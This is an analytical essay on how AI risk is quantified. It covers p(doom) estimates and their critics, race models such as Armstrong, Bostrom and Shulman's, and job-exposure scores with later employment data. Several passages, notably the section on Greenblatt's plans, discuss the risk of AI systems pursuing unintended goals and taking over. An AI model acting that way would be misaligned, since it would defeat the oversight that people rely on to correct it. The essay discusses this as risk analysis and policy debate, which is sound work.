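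A single probability of catastrophe also leaves out who would be responsible for it. Grey and Segerie describe how tobacco companies learned from their own research that cigarettes cause cancer, then went on selling them and paid for campaigns to deny it. A doctor can accurately tell a smoker her risk of cancer without mentioning any of this, but a court would have to consider it when deciding what the companies owe her. Race models do include AI developers' choices in the calculation, though they leave out much else.

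A probability of catastrophe also leaves out who takes the risk and who gets the reward. Grey and Segerie argue that AI companies can keep the benefits of their decisions while society bears much of the harm. A patient might accept a 10 per cent chance of dying in an operation because she will probably die without it. If a company exposed her neighbours to the same chance of death to increase its profits, the percentage would be the same, but the neighbours would have no choice and no reason to accept. AI differs somewhat from both cases. Its benefits could reach people far outside the companies, including people with diseases that nobody can yet cure, and some of them might gladly take the risk, but nobody has asked them. A p(doom) would be the same whether everyone had agreed to the risk or refused it.

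Scholars who study quantification argue that commensuration, by making unlike harms comparable, can turn a dispute about power into a dispute about an amount. At Pine Flat, a struggle over who would control the water became an argument about the size of its benefits. Similarly, people who argue over whether the risk from AI is 1 or 10 per cent may never discuss whether a few companies should be allowed to impose either risk on everyone else.

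The size of the risk still matters to that second question. Hardly anyone would demand a vote on a one-in-a-trillion risk, and a high probability may be what makes people ask who gave the companies permission. The complaint is stronger when the harm is a change in who holds power. If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That could happen without any deaths, and it would then not add to the panel's probability of a global catastrophe.

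### Yudkowsky's question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, is among the best-known people warning that AI will cause human extinction, but he wishes people would stop exchanging p(doom)s. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post, reproduces his reasons. First, he argues that a useful estimate would be "action-conditional", meaning it would depend on what people do. He also points out that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how the future works, as Maya and Tom do.

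Yudkowsky also thinks intuitions about doom are at best rough *log-odds*, and he doubts that forcing them into a number helps. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which 1 to 10 per cent is as big a step as 50 to about 92 per cent. He adds that most people lack the basic forecasting training they would need to give a meaningful answer. Finally, he complains that a p(doom) works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

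He would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One reader on the forum answered that if human-level AI needs far more computing power than today's models, they would want a permanent global halt, enforced by a joint treaty between China and the United States. But if someone could produce it by adapting an existing model for less than $50 million, the reader thought that perhaps no policy would be enough. We could not have learned from a percentage which governments the plan relies on, or that it depends on how much computing power human-level AI needs.

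*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) answers a similar question at length by proposing that countries agree to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist. It starts from a 2025 book that predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but it also considers what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 per cent.

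Other readers found Yudkowsky's question as troublesome as p(doom). One asked whose policy he meant, since a United Nations treaty, a US regulation and a change of heart among the top researchers are very different. The same reader thought that asking for a single sufficient policy favours dramatic measures over several modest ones that would work together. Someone replied that a set of measures is also a policy, which seems right.

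A harder objection is that no policy prevents extinction with certainty. Yudkowsky might want one that leaves a 50 per cent risk, or 10, or 1, and nobody can name the minimum policy without knowing which. One reader dismissed this as pedantry, arguing that someone who asks how to fix a door should be told to replace the broken hinge, not given the probability that the new hinge will work. Another reader thought the future was nothing like a door. If asked in 1920 for the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for the next fifty years, people could have discussed what would make peace more likely, but no one could have named a policy that would guarantee it.

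Yudkowsky's question therefore still needs a probability somewhere, if only to say how much risk is acceptable. Nor does it replace a modest use of p(doom) that *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends, which is to find out quickly where a conversation should begin. If an employee of a leading AI company says less than 1 per cent, the writer explains the basic arguments, but if the employee says 80 per cent, the two can go straight to discussing what someone in that job should do. The writer agrees that the number is of little use between people who already know the arguments.

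### Forecasts that name a policy

A forecaster can account for the choices that a single probability leaves out by giving a separate probability for each policy. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort to keep AI systems from pursuing goals their makers never intended. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of careful development and heavy investment in safety. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. Plan C relies on the leading company to use a lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that otherwise does little, and Plan E involves almost no effort.

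Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who thought them equally likely would put the overall risk at 41 per cent. That figure would not show that the risk is more than ten times higher under Plan E than under Plan A.

The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* uses a similar set of plans and also rates Plan A much better than the rest. But its goal is to avoid dictatorship by people using AI as well as takeover by AI itself. A plan that gave one government control of the technology might make AI takeover less likely but dictatorship more likely, so a forecaster would need to estimate both risks.

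Forecasters have also tried this in groups. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* describes a workshop where about 20 people, including AI experts, policy experts and professional forecasters, estimated how likely developments such as self-improving AI would be with and without a particular government policy. They also estimated how likely governments would be to adopt a policy if some warning event came first.

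In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck suggests a forecast template that names both a decision and the company making it. His example is the probability that, if OpenAI released a future model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger protections against biological misuse, an AI-assisted biological incident would kill at least a million people by June 2029. Access to GPT-7 would have to be a substantial cause of the deaths.

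A forecast of the risk under a given policy can mislead people about whether the policy works. Suppose governments will sign a treaty if, and only if, they see alarming signs of danger. If the signs appear, the risk is 50 per cent without a treaty and 25 per cent with one. If they don't, the risk is 2 per cent without a treaty and 1 per cent with one. The treaty halves the risk in both cases. But a forecaster should put the risk at 25 per cent in worlds with a treaty and 2 per cent in worlds without one, and someone comparing those figures might wrongly conclude that the treaty raises the risk.

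Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts of what different policies would cause are more relevant to decisions than his own conditional forecasts, which can signal that some action is needed but "do not reveal the right action". Greenblatt's figures need the same care, because a world that agreed on Plan A would probably have more cautious leaders and friendlier great powers than one that settled for Plan E. Some of the difference in risk may come from those conditions rather than from the plans themselves.

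People also tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a number. The forum post about Yudkowsky's thread proposed asking what the risk would be if somebody built superintelligence soon with present techniques. A reader objected that builders would use whatever techniques existed by then, and that people would quote the answer as a forecast of where the world is heading. The second worry is reasonable, given what happened to the date in Hubinger's estimate.

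A forecaster can add a date or a policy to a probability more easily than they can account for consent. They could also estimate separately how a policy would affect citizens of different countries, or how much of the profit would go to a company's shareholders. But if the US government adopted Plan B and the risk of takeover fell, people elsewhere could accept the forecast and still object that another country had chosen for them how much risk to take.

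## What do models of an AI race assume, and what do they justify?

A p(doom) includes a guess about what AI developers will decide. A race model is an attempt to calculate those decisions from each developer's options, its possible gains and losses, and what it knows about its rivals.

### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of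 disaster.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, two teams know each other's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ, it can be more careful than the follower by up to Δ and still finish first. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can respond in two ways.

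- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then expects almost *s* − Δ.

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as losing pays at least as well:

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can be completely safe without losing.

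With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6. The follower's expected payoff is 0.2 if it loses (0.4 × 0.5) and at most 0.2 if it overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it stays behind. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the follower's expected payoff would have been 0.3 from losing and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would have reduced its own safety level to win.

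### Enmity, numbers and information

In the full model, each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is larger, teams differ more in capability, and cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows all of them. The table gives the probability of disaster that their formulas produce when μ is 1.

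| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams both make disaster more likely in every column. But when skill matters more and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make disaster less likely. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from about 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only teams with low capability take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is less likely than the best of two to have low capability.

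Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A leader who can see a rival close behind has to give up a lot of safety to stay ahead. Teams that don't know even their own capabilities all choose the same level of safety. The researchers recommend building trust between teams, sharing technology, merging projects, and favouring research in which reducing safety gains little.

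The paper later appeared in the journal *AI & Society*, and people still cite it in policy arguments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it in a discussion warning that developers willing to "throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first. The model describes a slightly different danger, in which the most capable team still wins in all three situations but competition has made it less careful.

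### Models that allow restraint

The teams in the 2013 model each choose a safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

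Suppose two firms' profits each grow by 10 per cent a year if both race, and safety research moves at half the firms' full speed. If both keep pace with safety research instead, their profits grow by only 5 per cent a year, but they run no risk of disaster. Racing therefore adds five percentage points of growth. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk doesn't depend on how far the firms get ahead of safety research, both do better by holding back if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above roughly 5 per cent.

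Either firm might still hope to gain by abandoning restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the danger is low, and that racing stops being an equilibrium when the danger is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, suggested that teams should sometimes keep what they know secret. The advice differs mainly because teams in the older model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Firms that keep watching each other can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of a response may deter the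 rival from doing so. Real AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so the newer model seems the better guide on this point.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can learn how to make a technology safer before they deploy it. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

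Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They describe four possible "worlds":

- *Safe Harmony*: both states pause.
- *Preemption*: both race.
- *Trust*: each would rather pause, but only if it expects the other to pause too.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the state behind it races to overtake.

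Which world the states are in depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, how uncertain it is whether anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's interest if that state considers losing control bad enough. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

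### Where the values come from

A reader can check the algebra in these papers without knowing or trusting the modellers. In that respect, race models come closer to Porter's mechanical objectivity than a p(doom) does. But the values that go into the formulas have to come from outside the algebra.

| Input | Model | Source of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of each team | Armstrong and colleagues | Random draw |
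| Enmity | Armstrong and colleagues | No data; the modellers try different values |
| Gap between the two states | Roussel and colleagues | Left open; computing power, research progress and GDP could help to measure it |
| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Roussel and colleagues | 15%, chosen in the light of expert surveys |
| Effect of capability on profits | Fudenberg and Koh | A formula chosen for simplicity |
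| Speed of safety research | Fudenberg and Koh | Left open |

The 2013 model subtracts safety from capability. This is a form of commensuration, because it assumes that each unit of precaution reduces progress by exactly one unit. The report gives no way to measure either unit.

The 15 per cent is a p(doom) used as an input to another calculation. Roussel and colleagues cite AI Impacts' 2023 survey and an earlier one with a higher figure for bad outcomes in general, but neither gives 15 per cent. They also assume that a pause carries no risk.

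The assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe affects whether racing is worthwhile. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. A state certain to win the race would have an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is negative when *C* is above about 5.7. With a 5 per cent risk, the payoff is negative only when *C* is above 19. AI Impacts also did not ask respondents to assume an unrestrained race, so their answers may understate its risk.

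*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to estimate how much racing results from valuing the present over the future, how much from ignoring the danger to others, and how much from the contest itself. The estimates come from a model calibrated to a period of very rapid AI progress. Nobody has yet observed that period in full, so the estimates depend on assumptions about it.

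Researchers can at least test how people behave in a race game. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round, and the game lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development always earns a company more in that round, but each unsafe choice increases the risk that the company will lose everything at the end. People's strategies varied more than those of leading language models, which tended towards extremes. Race models in which every player calculates the equilibrium leave out much of this variety.

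### What the models fix in advance

The modeller decides who is in the race. In these papers the players are teams, firms or states, and each acts as a single decision-maker. Workers cannot refuse to build a system, voters cannot object to it, and no regulator can stop it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can choose to be careful, but someone always builds the AI. Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause, but assume that all a firm loses in a disaster is its future profits. They note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared about the harm to society.

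The groups missing from these models do sometimes act. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the speed of AI progress. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but their model includes public opinion only as something that changes how a state weighs the danger.

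The models also assume that there is a prize and that the players want it. The strength of that desire is adjustable in the 2013 model, where teams with zero enmity take complete precautions. The prize itself is harder to remove. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in AI would become military domination. He has these doubts about the prize even though he takes the rivalry seriously and thinks the United States should not simply stop while China continues.

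The assumptions of some models make a race almost inevitable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. It concludes that competition "structurally locks the world into a high-risk equilibrium". In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula does not include catastrophe, so a country that judged its security this way would never have a reason to slow down.

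*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes catastrophe, but finds that it cancels out when a country compares its options. Suppose winning brings a gain of 1 and, whoever wins, AGI carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which every country loses 10. The expected loss is 2, so a country expects 1 − 2 = −1 if it wins and 0 − 2 = −2 if it lets its rival win. Racing looks better however large the disaster is, because the same loss is subtracted from both outcomes.

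The cancellation depends on the assumption that one country's restraint does not reduce the danger. If holding back gave safety research more time and cut the risk to 5 per cent, the country that held back would expect −0.5, which is better than −1. Much of the difference between fatalistic and more hopeful models lies in this assumption.

### Can talk of a race create one?

*Performativity* is the tendency of a model or forecast to change the behaviour it describes. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money. In 2018, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a similar objection to talk of an AI race, and Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to it in 2025. He already knew the formal work, since Armstrong and colleagues thank him for discussing their model.

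One objection to race models is that calling AI development a race helps make it one. A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to speed up, and the rival can then cite that as a reason for its own programme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race. The usual payoff table for a prisoner's dilemma leaves this out because it compares racing and pausing while holding the opponent's choice fixed.

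The 2013 model can show how much this might matter. Suppose race talk makes two teams more hostile, so that enmity, or how much each team minds losing, rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while everything else, including the leader's advantage of 0.2, stays the same. The leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and the probability of disaster rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race whatever anyone says if the danger is low enough. The results suggest that talk would matter most in the middle region, where either outcome is stable, so a widespread belief that everyone else is racing could determine which one occurs. The Trust world in Roussel and colleagues' model has the same property.

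It is hard to say how much race talk has changed, because nobody can observe the past decade without it to see whether companies would have competed less. After the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against stopping. According to Roussel and colleagues, the think tank cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. Each country's plans can be used in the other as an argument against stopping, but Alibaba also had ordinary commercial reasons to invest.

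Modellers can reply that a simple model shows what somebody could change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity and the number of competitors, and Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research favours restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside authority to enforce it. But if the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only when the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large.

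This is a good defence of these papers, most of which examine ways out of a race. But readers who remember only the word "race" can still be misled, and the defence is weaker for models whose assumptions rule out those ways out.

### Arguments for speed and for restraint

US officials have used the idea of a race mainly to argue for speed. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that in September 2026 President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". The article argues that, in Roussel and colleagues' model, such statements assume the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for agreement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* finds that many US policymakers and think tanks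 similarly expect whoever first reaches something like AGI to win.

These statements cite no formal model. To support them with one, an official would have to say how dangerous racing is and how its dangers compare with losing. "Whoever wins AI, wins" includes no estimate of the danger, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, racing is inevitable only if the danger is low.

The same reasoning can support slowing the other side down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China's Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic also argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI.

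*Pacing the Frontier* uses competition to argue for coordination. It warns that AI companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace. The statement cites no model and never uses the word "race", though some signatories do in their personal comments. Its description of the problem resembles the Trust world, where each side would hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same.

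The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter asks for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported it as an appeal to slow development. One signatory, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He was counting on performativity too, since a public statement can make a company more willing to hold back if it shows that people at rival companies want the same thing. IFP, a think tank, has since recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

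In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress. He blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" and proposed three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Fudenberg and Koh's finding about hidden capabilities supports the first step, because evaluators inside a company could see progress that its rivals cannot.

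The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the essay as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". An appeal for restraint that also promises to keep China behind may increase hostility between the two countries, which the appeal needs to reduce.

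The New Indian Express places Amodei's proposal in the Subversion world, where the leader slows down and the state behind it does not. It argues that, in the model, a laggard stops racing if it comes to fear catastrophe more, but not if its chips are taken away. This may be too strong, because the model counts computing power as part of the gap between the states, and a laggard with no chance of overtaking has little to gain from racing. The newspaper is more convincing on verification. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

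Other critics ask who would control the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that regulation can change the incentives, and questions whether the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that the proposed rules would protect large companies from new competitors. A model whose only players are AI developers leaves out this possible harm to customers and smaller firms.

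*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes workers as one force that can push companies towards safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but it describes a kind of pressure that the formal models above leave out.

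In the same essay, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and he rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposes laws that would limit the speed of AI progress, yet calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But the feasibility of a pause also depends on those choices, and when the head of a leading AI company calls it infeasible, he gives other developers and governments a reason not to try.

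## What do job exposure scores measure, and what do they justify?

Exposure scores cover workers' jobs, which race models mostly leave out, and they have become the main numbers used to describe AI's economic harms. They do not measure catastrophe, but many accounts include mass job loss among structural risks because competition could push firms to cause it.

Exposure scores are also closer than a p(doom) or a race model to the rule-bound calculation that Porter studied. An outsider can apply the published instructions to a single task and dispute the rating.

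### From a list of tasks to a score

The best-known scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which made the language models they assessed. The title is a pun, meaning that GPTs, the models behind ChatGPT, are also "general-purpose technologies", which spread throughout an economy and prompt further inventions, as the steam engine did.

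They started from O\*NET, a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. The tasks are quite specific, such as cashing cheques for a casino's customers or setting up a patient's ventilator. For each task, the question was whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs, without lowering the quality. There were three main labels:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves less than half the time, or makes the result worse. Repairing faulty equipment is E0 because it takes hands.
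- **E1, direct exposure.** A worker could halve the time using the model through a chat window, for example to translate a text or summarise a document of medium length.
- **E2, exposure with added software.** The model alone isn't enough, but somebody could build a program around it that would halve the time. Prescribing allergy medicine is E2, because software could suggest diagnoses and draft the prescription, although a doctor would still have to decide.

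Eloundou and colleagues labelled the plainly physical activities themselves, and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled most of the rest. An early version of GPT-4 then rated every task under similar instructions.

The last step turns the labels into one number for each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues calculate three versions, which differ only in how they count E2 tasks. For example, an occupation might have 20 equally important tasks, of which 5 are E1, 8 are E2 and 7 are E0.

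| Measure | Weight of an E2 task | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | 0 | 5 ÷ 20 | 0.25 |
| β (beta) | ½ | (5 + 4) ÷ 20 | 0.45 |
| ζ (zeta) | 1 | (5 + 8) ÷ 20 | 0.65 |

They usually report β. Its weight of one half represents the extra investment that new software needs, which they did not measure. In some calculations, they also give tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. If the five E1 tasks in the example were supplemental and the other fifteen core, α would fall from 0.25 to 0.14.

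The main results, published in 2023, were that about 80 per cent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19 per cent could have at least half affected. With a chat window alone, workers could do about 15 per cent of all tasks in half the time. With added software, that share rose to between 47 and 56 per cent.

These figures are out of date because the instructions described a model that could process only 2,000 words of context and had no information about the past year. Current systems have neither limit, but economists still use the ratings to decide which jobs count as exposed.

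The 19 per cent figure depends heavily on giving E2 tasks a weight of one half. In the human ratings, 3 per cent of workers are in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed if E2 tasks are not counted, and up to 49 per cent are in occupations with at least half exposed if E2 tasks count in full. The occupation in the example has 13 exposed tasks out of 20, but it would not be in the 19 per cent because its β is 0.45.

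### Where judgement enters

Eloundou and colleagues call their 50 per cent threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters would find it easy to interpret. To assign the E2 label, raters must also judge software that nobody has built. Under the instructions, the label applies if such software is "easy to imagine", and people who work with language models every day may imagine it more easily than nurses or plumbers would.

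The human raters knew the models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and often could not see which occupation an activity belonged to. Barbers were rated as fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to ignoring how much each task matters to the job. They also admit that some jobs may not break down into tasks at all, and write that if most don't, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

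People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in about 81 per cent of cases. Each gave that label to only about 15 per cent of tasks, so two raters who picked that many at random would still agree about 75 per cent of the time. The correlation between the E1 labels from people and GPT-4 was only 0.22. They matched better on the broader measures, with a correlation of 0.59 for β. Under ζ, people rated 15 occupations as fully exposed, while GPT-4 rated 86 that way.

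Having GPT-4 rate all 19,265 tasks with the same instructions moves human judgement from the individual ratings to the prompt, although the procedure looks mechanically objective. Eloundou and colleagues adjusted their prompt until GPT-4's answers agreed better with a sample of human labels, including their own, so the two sets of ratings are not independent. When they tried a slightly different wording, the average score fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

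### Three different 47 per cents

The most famous earlier figure came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who put 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of automation. According to Eloundou and colleagues, experts labelled the occupations they felt sure about, and a statistical model estimated the rest from those labels. The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations whose estimated risk was above a cut-off.

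*GPTs are GPTs* reports the same number twice, with other meanings. If the human raters' E1 and E2 labels are both counted in full, 47 per cent of *tasks* are exposed, and 47 per cent of *occupations* have at least half their tasks exposed. The three figures do not confirm one another, because they count different things and are not all about the same technology.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built an index by linking what AI systems can do to the human abilities each occupation requires, rather than by rating its tasks one by one. Newer measures are based on what people use AI for. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use one of these, the Anthropic Economic Index, alongside the 2023 scores. The index sorts the requests people make to Anthropic's model Claude by O\*NET task, and separates requests that hand a task over to the AI from those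 in which a person works with it.

| Measure | What it rates | Where the ratings come from |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | Experts, extended by a statistical model |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Abilities that occupations require | Links between those abilities and AI capabilities |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | People and GPT-4 |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Tasks | Records of what people ask Claude to do |

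The measures differ partly on which occupations are exposed. Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with eight earlier ones from several research teams. After controlling for the other measures, they found that occupations with a high Frey–Osborne score tended to have slightly lower exposure to language models, and that Felten's index was mostly unrelated. They think this is partly because language models do little for manual work, and partly because the methods differ. The older measures and wages together still account for 60 to 72 per cent of the variation in the new scores, so the old and new measures overlap considerably.

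Unlike ratings of technical potential, usage records show what people have adopted. But the records come from one company's customers. An occupation whose workers prefer a rival's model, or whose employers forbid AI, would look less exposed than it is.

### From saved time to someone's job

An exposure score estimates how much time AI could save, but the effect on workers also depends on several other things, including demand for what they produce. Suppose a translation agency employs 100 people and AI halves the time each job takes. For the same exposure score, the agency would still need all 100 people if lower prices doubled demand for translations, but only 60 if demand grew by 20 per cent.

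Wages are just as hard to predict from a score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on jobs that are partly automated. When a technology takes over the tasks that need little expertise, the occupation may employ fewer people at higher pay, but when it takes over the expert tasks, pay may fall. A score that counts both kinds of task alike can't distinguish these cases.

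Bargaining power and ownership also affect what happens to workers. If AI saves a bookkeeper two hours a day, she might go home early, take on more clients for the same salary, or find that her employer has dismissed a colleague. The outcome will depend largely on her contract and what the owners plan to do with the savings. Eloundou and colleagues mention that jobs could become more precarious before AI automates them fully, for instance if staff writers become freelancers. If a writer kept her work but lost her sick pay, the score would not reflect the loss. The score also leaves out tasks that don't exist yet, because O\*NET can list only what people already do.

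Firms also have to choose to use AI. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tested one influence on that choice in a survey experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. All the managers imagined that their firm had a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. Some read that the tasks were standardised, and others that they required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. The managers then rated, on a five-point scale, how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring a beginner.

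Willingness was 0.54 points lower for the complex tasks. So two firms could employ people in the same occupation, with the same exposure score, but make different decisions because one gives its beginners harder work. The experiment measured what managers said about an imaginary case, though, and they may hire differently when they have to pay the wages.

Before the experiment, Rost and Stephany asked managers how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. On average, managers expected to hire fewer experienced staff and fewer beginners, with a larger cut for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would want additional experienced staff to supervise the AI. If those cuts happen, firms may later run short of experienced workers, because most of them learn the trade in entry-level jobs.

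### What has happened to employment

ADP, a payroll company, gave Brynjolfsson and colleagues access to anonymous records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's β ratings and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

Across all ages, exposure made little difference. Employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. The 2023 scores would so far have been wrong as a forecast of mass job losses.

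For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, there were about 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a gap of 19 per cent, because 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. The gap was 15 per cent in data to July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

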